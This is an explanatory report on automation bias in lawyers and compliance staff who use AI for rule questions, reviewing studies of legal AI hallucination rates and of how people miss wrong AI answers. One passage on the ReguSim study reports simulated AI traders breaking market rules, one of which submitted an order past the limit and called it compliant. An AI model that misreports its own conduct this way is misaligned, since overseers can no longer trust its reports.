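# Automation bias in lawyers and compliance staff who rely on AI for answers about rules

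## What automation bias is, and what it takes to check an answer about a rule

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. Researchers first described it among people flying with computer aids, and later found it among doctors and nurses. It now matters for lawyers, tax advisers and compliance professionals (staff who work out what rules require of an organisation and see that it follows them), because many of them put questions about rules to AI systems, and employers, courts and regulators expect them to catch wrong answers.

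Suppose a payments company wants to launch a card on which customers can keep a balance overnight, and its compliance officer asks an AI tool whether the company must notify the regulator first. The tool answers, in three confidently worded paragraphs, that no notice is necessary because section 14 of the notification rules applies only to a firm that starts a new licensed activity, and this firm already has its licence. The officer clicks the answer's link to section 14, sees that the section exists and deals with notification, and writes "no notice required" in the launch file.

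The answer has two errors. Section 14 also covers material changes to an activity the firm already carries on, and the officer had that text on the screen but did not read that far. The answer also omits a regulation on customer money that requires thirty days' notice of any product that holds balances overnight. The misreading of section 14 is a hallucination, the usual name for AI output that is false or unsupported by the source it cites.

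The tone of the answer gave no warning, and practical questions may make this worse. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four commercial AI models statistics that could not support a claim of cause and effect, and framed the question either as an academic one or as a request for practical advice. Between 92% and 100% of the academic answers, depending on the model, avoided the causal claim, compared with 7% to 18% of the practical answers. These figures do not transfer to questions about rules, but compliance questions are nearly always practical. Okumura also argues that fluent explanations make advice more credible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, treats it as plausible that such explanations also make people check less, but found no study that had tested this directly.

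### Errors of commission and errors of omission

An error of commission is acting on something wrong that the AI said, as when the officer relies on its misreading of section 14. An error of omission is missing something because the AI did not mention it, as when the officer overlooks the customer-money regulation.

Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, that reviewing a tool's output cannot reveal an omission, even in principle. A reader can check an error of commission against the record, because the false statement and the citation that should support it are both on the page. An omission leaves nothing on the page to check, so to find it the reviewer has to redo the research that the tool was supposed to do.

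That claim is slightly too strong for experts. A specialist in customer-money rules would notice the gap in the card answer within seconds, by drawing on knowledge from outside the answer. But people often consult an AI tool because they lack that knowledge.

Written answers also make the two errors harder to tell apart. In a cockpit, an omission usually meant that a warning light stayed dark. In the card case, the answer left out a regulation and so stated a false conclusion, "no notice is necessary", with a real citation beside it. Even a careful check of that citation doesn't test whether a regulation is missing.

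### The early research in cockpits and clinics

In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. They used "automation bias" for the errors of omission and commission people make when they treat automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Aircraft designers had introduced automation to reduce human error, but some worried that it would also cause errors.

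Some of the clearest numbers on automation bias come from an experiment described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA. In the experiment, 80 undergraduates tracked a target on a simulated flight display while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. Everyone who had the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

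Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Overestimating the aid does not explain this, because the students who used it underrated it and still deferred to it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Scepticism did help somewhat, as students who thought the aid gave more bad instructions followed fewer of them. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task made the most commission errors.

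The same experiment also provides the best argument for using such tools. Although the aid created new errors, students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Errors did not fall when people were told that they must verify every instruction, when the word "Verify" was added to each instruction, or when a second person sat at the display. Explaining the two types of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six to 2.59 but had no effect on omissions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the wider literature and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals.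 Their conclusion about prevention seems right on this evidence, though the drop in commission errors suggests that training can reduce the bias.

Clinical research is a closer comparison to office work, because the aids it studied often gave written advice. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) pooled four studies in which clinicians read heart tracings or checked drug orders, sometimes with erroneous computer output in front of them. Their decisions matched the computer's error 54% of the time when they saw the erroneous output, compared with 42% when they didn't. This is a 26% increase in relative risk (confidence interval 11% to 44%).

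The clinicians in the 42% made the same mistake on their own, so agreement with a wrong answer does not prove that the machine misled anyone. The measure Goddard considers clearest counts only cases in which a person had the right answer, saw the advice and switched to a wrong one. This happened in 6% to 11% of cases in four studies that recorded it. In one of them, advice turned 6% of diagnoses from right to wrong and 12% from wrong to right.

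Later work has found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 40 test cases, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. We can therefore infer little from these figures about rates in ordinary practice, but they do suggest that experience only partly protects against wrong suggestions.

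None of these people were compliance staff, and the cockpit task looks especially remote from compliance work. But Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in single tasks, though researchers had previously thought it required several tasks competing for attention. The single tasks were typically ones that involved diagnosis and in which checking the aid's output was complex. Working out whether a rule applies to a product fits that description well. The students in the flight simulator could also check the aid by glancing at a gauge that was never wrong, but nobody has an equivalent for a notification rule.

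### Bias, neglect and sensible delegation

Suppose three officers file the same wrong answer about the overnight card. The first opened section 14, had the text that contradicted the answer in front of them, and deferred to the AI. The second never opened the section. The third works for a firm that had tested the tool on several hundred past notification questions, found it almost always right, and decided to check only a sample of its answers.

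The launch files look identical, but the causes differ. Deferring to the tool after looking at the source is automation bias in the strict sense, while never looking is neglect. Relying on a tool with a good measured record is delegation, which can be sensible even though some errors will get through, as it can be with a good subordinate. Researchers often count neglect as part of automation bias because both involve too little checking, but the two need different remedies. A firm can cure neglect by making people open the source, but that doesn't help someone who opens it and misses the problem.

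To tell these apart, an experimenter needs a record of who looked. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) kept such a record in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe from lists of medicines, each containing one that was dangerous for the patient. The software had a built-in drug reference, and a log recorded every use of it. In some scenarios the software gave no alerts. In others it gave wrong ones, flagging a safe medicine and failing to flag the dangerous one.

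Fewer students looked up the dangerous medicine when they had wrong alerts than when they had none. Students with no alerts spent 34% of their time in the drug reference, compared with 26.6% for those with wrong alerts and 18.2% for those with correct ones. Some students also made the omission error despite opening the page that would have prevented it. The figure was 46% with wrong alerts and 35% with no alerts, so a good part of this failure was ordinary misreading that the software did not cause.

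That last figure could reflect sensible delegation. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment, found that correct alerts cut errors sharply, while wrong alerts produced more errors than no alerts. Checking less makes sense when the alerts are right, but the students could not tell from an alert whether it was right.

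Anyone who delegates work to an AI tool therefore needs evidence that the tool is reliable for that particular task. Williams gives the examples of a lawyer who has found a tool reliable for summarising short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from long ones, and a lawyer who uses a tool tuned to one state's law in another state. Past success is a poor guide in both cases. It can mislead even when the task stays the same, because vendors change models without renaming them.

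### What checking an answer involves

For an answer about a rule, a complete check has five parts.

1. **The source exists.** Looking up a section number or a case name takes a minute or so. It exposes a fabricated citation, which is a reference to a case, statute or document that does not exist.
2. **The source supports the claim.** The checker reads the provision, with any definitions it depends on, and compares it with the answer. This exposes a misrepresented source: a real document cited for something that is not in it. A short section takes minutes, a long judgment considerably more.
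3. **The source is in force.** Legislatures amend statutes and courts overrule cases, so, as Williams notes, a tool that has not changed can begin to give stale answers. A maintained legal database usually settles the point quickly, although transitional provisions can complicate it.
4. **The source covers this jurisdiction and these facts.** The jurisdiction is normally quick to confirm, but people still get it wrong: Williams reports a New York judge's complaint about AI-assisted filings that ignore the appellate decisions binding on the court. The facts are harder. Whether an overnight balance is a "material change" calls for legal judgment and for details of the product that the AI may never have had.
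5. **Nothing is missing.** Some other rule, exception or later decision may change the result. To rule that out, the checker has to search the law afresh.

The officer in the invented example did only the first check, which is the easiest to do and document but would have caught neither error. Reading all of section 14 would have caught the misstatement. Only the last check, or prior knowledge, would have revealed the customer-money regulation.

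Confirming that a provision exists, has the wording claimed and is still in force takes little time compared with the research that the AI replaced. Applying it to the facts takes longer, and searching for what is missing amounts to doing the job again. A reviewer who does all of this loses most of the time the AI saved. Williams lists what a lawyer can do when checking takes this much work: turn down the task, do it without AI, use AI only for the parts she can check, redo the work in full, or check what she can and accept the remaining risk. Most busy reviewers presumably do the last, often without having decided to. For the card question, it looks better to split the task, so that the AI finds candidate provisions and a person searches for exceptions before seeing the AI's conclusion.

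### Two rates and a worked example

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, judged answer by answer. Williams reduces it to two rates that anyone can measure for a given tool and task: the share of correct answers that reviewers accept, and the share of wrong answers that they catch. The second is called the detection rate. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who rejects every answer has a perfect detection rate but gets no use from the tool.

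The number of errors that get through depends on the tool and the reviewer together:

errors passed = answers × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

In an illustrative example, a department asks its AI tool 1,000 questions. The tool gets 5% wrong, and reviewers catch 20% of those errors. The department then buys a better tool that gets 2% wrong, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 10% of its errors. Both error rates are lower than those Williams cites for commercial legal research tools, which gave wrong or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

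| | Wrong answers | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool, 20% detection | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Better tool, 10% detection | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Better tool, had detection stayed at 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The fall in vigilance let two more errors through. The better tool more than made up for this, and would have done so with no review at all, since it makes only 20 errors and 40 used to get through. Goddard cites several studies in which people monitored highly reliable systems less well, which is evidence that vigilance does fall in this way. But that alone doesn't make a more accurate tool a bad purchase. Something else, such as more serious errors, would also be needed to turn a large gain in accuracy into a loss.

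The table's main omission is how serious each error was. A missed licence condition can matter more than a hundred wrong form numbers, and the two extra errors might be of either kind.

The review also now finds few errors for the time it takes. Reviewers used to catch one error in every 100 answers they read, and now they catch one in every 500. At ten minutes an answer, each catch takes about 83 hours of reading, up from about 17.

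The department would struggle to see any of this from its own records, which contain only the errors that someone caught. Caught errors fell from ten to two, so the new tool appears five times as accurate, but it is only two and a half times as accurate. The rest of the apparent improvement comes from reviewers catching a smaller share of the errors. To tell the two effects apart, the department needs some answers it already knows to be right or wrong, because someone has either redone the research or planted errors on purpose.

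## How often legal AI tools are wrong, and which errors look right

Several research groups have tested legal AI tools with questions whose answers they already knew. The best-known test is *Hallucination-Free?*, by Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale, published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025. In the spring of 2024, the team tested three products that lawyers pay for, with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison. The products were Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

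### The Stanford test

The researchers wrote more than 200 questions and preregistered them, which means they put the question set on record before running the test. This stops a team from keeping only the questions that embarrass a product. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the team's own summary, describes four types of question:

- general research, such as what a court held or how a doctrine works
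- questions that depend on place or time, such as a recent change in the law
- questions with a false premise, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she was in the majority
- recall of simple facts

An answer counted as hallucinated if it got the law or the facts wrong, or if it cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without supporting authority counted as incomplete.

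Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately and Westlaw 42%, and their remaining answers (18% and 25%) were incomplete. Refusals are easy to spot, so the hallucination rate among answers that look finished matters more to a reviewer. That rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and 44% for Westlaw. For example, Ask Practical Law AI had an overall hallucination rate close to that of Lexis+ AI, but only because it refused 62% of the questions, and it answered just 18% accurately.

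Answer length explains part of the gap in hallucination rates between the two main products. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). A longer answer has more statements that can be wrong and takes longer to check. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's, with the same chance of error per word, roughly 26% of them would have contained a hallucination, which would close a little over half the gap.

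These error rates are probably higher than a compliance department would see on routine questions, because the researchers designed the test to be challenging. Many of the test questions were also about American case law, while compliance questions are more often about a statute or regulation.

### How a tool with the right database gets the law wrong

All three products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the AI fetches documents from a database and then writes an answer from them. Typically, software turns the question and the stored documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and passes their text to a language model. This makes invented cases much rarer, because the model can copy names and citations from real documents. But the software may fetch the wrong documents, and even when it doesn't,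 the model may misread them.

The fetching step searches for text with similar meaning, which is a poor guide to legal relevance. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), a practitioner's review of the study, describes several of the study's examples. One question asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which deals with mistakes of fact in criminal cases. Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a similar phrase for an unrelated idea. Another question asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and Lexis+ AI produced a real case decided by a different judge.

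Similar wording is also no evidence that a decision is still law. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the standard for abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had discarded that test in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overruled, but took its answer from that case's discussion of an earlier decision that was no longer good law.

Other errors arise when the tool writes its answer. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as valid and cited the decision that overruled it as authority. Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which cannot happen. The tools also sometimes confused a party's argument with the court's decision. A reader who clicked the link in such an answer would find a real judgment containing roughly the same words.

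A language model can even give a verdict that hardly depends on the rule it was given. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether documents complied with a rule, then deleted the rule or reversed its obligations. Deletion changed about 5% of verdicts and reversal 7%. The models were older, with downloadable weights, and many cases were easy enough to judge without the rule. Still, a correct rule printed beside a verdict is weak evidence that the model used the rule to reach the verdict.

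### The vendors' objections and the nearest thing to a retest

Thomson Reuters fairly complained that the first version of the Stanford study tested only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and templates, and compared it with a LexisNexis product for general legal research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The company then granted access. Westlaw's tool was more accurate than Ask Practical Law AI but hallucinated about twice as often.

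LexisNexis objected that the researchers had never contacted it, that they defined hallucination too broadly, and that they ran their tests before a major upgrade in late April 2024. Both companies said their own testing showed lower rates, but neither published the data.

Much of this dispute is about what "hallucination" means. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that a linked citation leads to a real document. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", referring to made-up cases and statutes. Both claims could be true of a tool that misdescribes the law in a third of its answers. The Stanford definition is more useful to someone checking answers because it also covers misdescribed cases, which do as much damage as invented ones and take longer to find.

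The objection about timing has become stronger, because the study covers neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the new version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025. The 17% and 33% figures therefore describe older products, and nobody appears to have rerun the same questions on the newer ones. The newer products still make mistakes. In April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found false quotations in briefs prepared with CoCounsel.

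The nearest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Legal RAG* by Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), a group that again includes Ho. It tested the features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI that survey all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a particular state had a particular unemployment insurance rule. These questions are closer to compliance work than the 2024 ones, but because the features are different, the results don't show whether the research assistants have improved. Westlaw got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with the 50% that answering "yes" every time would have scored.

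The two products made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw found 91% of the real rules but also reported 596 that did not exist, according to the answer key. For example, when asked which states can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it misread laws on deducting child support. Lexis+ AI reported only 97 nonexistent rules but found just 29% of the real ones. A compliance officer could catch Westlaw's errors of commission by reading every provision it cited, but doing the same for Lexis+ AI would not reveal most of its errors of omission.

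Some of this may be due to the test. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the context. When they asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of fifty, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. The researchers also compared the products with STARA, a tool some of them had helped build, and it scored 83%. US Department of Labor attorneys had compiled the answer key, which also had gaps, but these explain few of Westlaw's apparent false alarms. The researchers rechecked 47 of them and found that only five were correct.

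Other products may do better. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports a test in which both legal and general AI systems matched or beat lawyers on accuracy in legal research. That result is relevant to whether to use such a tool, but a tool that beats the average lawyer can still leave errors for a reviewer to catch.

### Invented citations in eight ChatGPT models

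Many people put legal questions to a general chatbot instead. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (released in late 2025). Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had found invented citations.

The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist, or if the volume and page number belonged to a case with a different name. The rate was about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models and fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. It rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

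OpenAI has released newer models since, so 6.57% may not be the current rate. The rise is still evidence that newer models don't always invent fewer citations. All these figures are minimums for citation errors, because the researchers did not count real cases cited for points they do not support.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, which adds to the work of checking even if the error rate stays the same. Documents in the experiment averaged about 11 citations. If each citation has a 1.23% chance of being false, independently of the others, a document with 11 citations has a 13% chance of containing at least one false one. With 22 citations, the chance is 24%, and the reviewer has twice as many cases to look up, most of which will be fine. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a document with only 11 citations has a 53% chance of containing a false one.

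The cases that AI models cite have also become less familiar. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, and half of the cases it named had been cited more than 500 times. For GPT-4o models, the median fell as low as 105. A litigator may notice from memory that the name or holding of a landmark case is wrong, but will have to look up an obscure one. Free databases have gaps, so failing to find a case there doesn't prove that the AI invented it.

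### Answers about current rules

Compliance staff cite cases less often than litigators do. They mostly need to know what a statute or regulation requires now. When one changes, a language model may have seen far more text about the old version than the new one.

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave 60 problems in Indian contract law to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity and Meta AI. For each problem, the tools had to give a verdict, the legal authority for it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Wrong verdicts with a confidence score of 9 or 10 made up 6.7% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.0% of Perplexity's and 31.7% of Meta AI's.

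Meta AI got 19 answers wrong, all with near-maximum confidence, so a user who checked only the answers that looked doubtful would have caught none of these errors. The prompt may have contributed to this confidence, since it included instructions for the tools to answer as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

ChatGPT got seven of the ten amendment problems right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. On the other 50 problems, they got 92%, 80% and 72% right. The researchers suggest that the tools did worse on the amendments because the mass of older judgments outweighs the newer statute. Ten problems are too few to establish that, especially since each tool got only one more right on the ten problems about damages and enforcement, which the researchers had included as settled law. Some of the errors could still hurt a business. For example, Perplexity made up a "7-day cure period" where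 the amended Act requires at least 30 days' written notice.

A German study, *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), provides better evidence that changes in the law cause errors. It used 115 questions, vetted by legal experts, about provisions that the legislature had amended after the models' training ended. The answer to each question depended on the amendment. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email. Until the end of 2024, the law required a signed letter, but an emailed objection has been valid since.

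| ChatGPT-5.1 on recently amended German law | Right outcome | Fully correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 40% | 0% |
| With web search | 47% | 3% |
| With a database filtered by date | 83% | 46–50% |

Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so 40% is no better than guessing. The prompt gave the model wording for declining to answer, but the model never used it when answering from memory. Web search helped less than one might expect. The model did much better with the filtered database because it contained only the versions in force on the date in question, but even then the reasoning was fully correct only about half the time.

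Prior and colleagues also tested the reverse problem, where the facts predate an amendment and the old rule applies. ChatGPT-5.2 with web search reached the right outcome on 47% of those questions, compared with 73% using the filtered database. Tax advisers face this problem whenever they work on an earlier year's return. The statutes in the study included the German income tax act and fiscal code, but the results do not separate tax questions from the others.

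An AI answer can match the published text of a law and still be wrong, because the EU sometimes corrects legislation after publishing it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions whose answers differ between the text as first published and the corrected text. In 57% of cases the models gave neither answer. When they gave one of the two, it was the erroneous one 45% of the time. All five wrongly answered that one safety test for plastics in contact with food is not mandatory. Someone who checked that answer against the regulation as first published would find that it matched.

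Accuracy also varies by jurisdiction. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a data-protection law governs a given matter. They were right 94% to 100% of the time on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 7% to 40% of the time on the Saudi equivalent. Asking in Arabic or English made little difference. A compliance team that had come to trust a tool on European questions would get little warning of its errors on Saudi ones, because 91% of the false citations came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Where a Saudi article did answer the question, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of it. Paid tools with the statute in their database should do better than these free models, which answered without looking up the law.

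Specialised products do not always give better answers than general ones. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) compared five specialised assistants with three off-the-shelf systems, two of which ran on GPT-5.5, on 110 questions about the EU's AI Act. Only two of the five specialised assistants consistently did better than the general ones. The organisers had approached about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, so developers with weaker products may have declined to take part. Rules can also go out of date quickly. The test used the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, and an amending law came into force on 27 July, before testing had finished.

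There is less evidence on financial rules. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that public tests of compliance reasoning are sparse, and that a model can score well on them and still get a local regulatory definition wrong. Luo, Jiang and colleagues' *ReguSim* (2026) covers the most recent models, but it tests conduct rather than answers. Acting as traders in a simulated market, GPT-6 Astra broke a market rule in 8.0% of the orders it submitted and Claude Fable in 11.5%. The setup encouraged some of these violations, since some prompts asked for maximum profit and some left out data needed to check an order. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro identified that a share had risen 15.4%, well past the 10% daily limit, then submitted a sale at that price and described it as compliant. A compliance answer can go wrong in the same way, by stating a rule correctly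 and then misapplying it.

### Which errors a reader can see

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem", although they get most of the attention. The table ranks five types of error from most to least visible. The ranking is based on how much work it takes to detect each type, because none of the tests above measured how often readers catch them.

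| Error | What the reader finds on opening the source | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | No such document | Looking up the citation |
| Wrong quotation | A real document without those words | Searching its text for the quotation |
| Misrepresented source | A real document, usually on the right subject | Reading and understanding the passage |
| Superseded rule | Text that supports the answer | Checking which version applied on the relevant date |
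| Missed exception | Text that supports the answer | Searching for rules the answer leaves out |

The first two need no legal judgment, so an assistant or software can look for them. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test how well software finds them.

Noticing that an AI tool has misrepresented a source takes a reader who knows the subject. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) quotes a public defender who asked the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the defender read the case and found that it did not say what the answer claimed. The Stanford researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

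When an AI answer relies on a superseded rule, opening the source can make the reader more confident in the error, because the source shows the same old wording. A well-maintained database may make this error easier to catch than a subtle misreading, but an old printout or saved PDF will not.

A missed exception ranks last because, like any omission, it leaves nothing on the page to check. Even specialists can miss rules they are looking for. A team of attorneys spends more than six months on the Department of Labor's survey of unemployment insurance law, yet Afane and colleagues found 135 provisions that it had left out.

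## Experiments that gave people wrong AI answers on purpose

Researchers measure how often people miss AI errors by giving them wrong answers on purpose and counting how many they reject.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments of this kind, in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers in total. The participants were university laboratory volunteers and people recruited through an online site, so the results are not direct evidence about compliance staff.

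### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The questions were seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Anyone can check such an answer in seconds by adding up the prices, so answers to these puzzles are far easier to verify than answers about rules.

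In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o that appeared next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate, 25 points more than people working alone, and 31.5% right when it was faulty, 14 points less (the paper's abstract gives 15). They opened the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time, rejecting about one wrong answer in five. They also rejected 7.3% of the right answers, so they may have rejected some of the wrong ones by luck.

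Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

News reports often repeat the 79.8% figure without its conditions. For example, The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. The figure comes from the first experiment only and covers only the puzzles where people chose to open the chatbot. They opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was set to give a wrong answer, so they accepted the wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles.

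Shaw and Nave also report that, across all three experiments, people adopted the wrong answer 73.2% of the time. This figure is lower partly because it includes a group in the third experiment who received pay and feedback and adopted the wrong answer only 57.9% of the time. People rejected the wrong answer in the other 26.8% of pooled cases. They ended with a correct answer in 19.7% of all pooled cases and with a different mistake in 7.1%.

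Both percentages overstate the harm because, as in the clinical studies, some people would have made the same mistake alone. Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI answer with little scrutiny, but they count every adopted wrong answer as a case of it, even if the person had already arrived at ten cents before the chatbot gave it as the answer. The loss of 14 points is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, the loss on those puzzles was about 27 points.

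### Deadlines, pay and feedback

The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the deadline cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. With the deadline, people who used the chatbot regularly solved 71.3% of puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Regular users without a deadline solved 20.4% of the puzzles it got wrong.

People followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with the deadline and 74.6% without it, so the deadline did not clearly make them more willing to follow it. But it did make them worse at replacing a wrong answer with the right one. In the pooled data, people under time pressure who saw a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle only 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less often than people without the deadline. A compliance officer with a launch that afternoon might well doubt an answer but have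 no time to work out a better one.

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested a remedy. One group earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed more of the right ones (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

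That is a real improvement, but the accuracy figures are less encouraging.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 14.3 points |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

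Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, including the one puzzle each person did without the chatbot. People also caught more of the chatbot's wrong answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, they still did much worse than they did alone, and the gap was at least as large as before.

Compliance staff would also have trouble getting the same feedback. Someone who wrongly files "no notice required" may hear about it from an examiner two years later, or never. Shaw and Nave tested the pay and the feedback together, so their results don't show how much either would help alone. If most of the improvement came from the feedback, bonuses for accuracy would do little in an office where nobody knows which answers were right.

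### When following the tool is reasonable

A good objection to calling any of this a bias is that a person who solves 46% of the puzzles alone should copy any tool she expects to be right more often than that, and people reasonably expect a modern chatbot to be. Shaw and Nave secretly made the tool give wrong answers when their participants had grounds to trust it. They partly accept this objection, writing that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person.

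The researchers understate how strongly their results support the objection. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, a chatbot would raise their overall accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. This one was right about half the time, and people who had it averaged about 51% accuracy, higher than people who didn't.

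How accurate a chatbot must be to help people depends on how good they already are at the task. In the group with pay and feedback, the chatbot raised scores by 16.8 points when it was right and lowered them by 18.7 when it was wrong, so it had to be right about 53% of the time to avoid lowering scores overall. A specialist who already gets 95% of notification questions right needs a far more accurate tool before deferring to it improves their results.

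*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is relevant to the objection because it studies a case where the tool does not deserve trust. In five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could always decline to answer. Little online text describes such details, and the AI model used, Step 3.5 Flash, got them wrong almost every time.

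In the unpaid groups from several of the experiments, people got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% right with it. In the experiment with the largest drop in admitted ignorance, the share of questions on which people said they didn't know fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with it, though this was not the same group of people as in the accuracy figures. The share fell similarly, from 35% to 1%, in another experiment where the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

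One experiment also measured confidence. Unpaid participants without the AI were about 30% confident on average and got 28% of the questions right, so as a group their confidence closely matched their accuracy. Those with the AI were 76% confident but got 10% right, so a manager could not have found their errors by asking whether they were sure.

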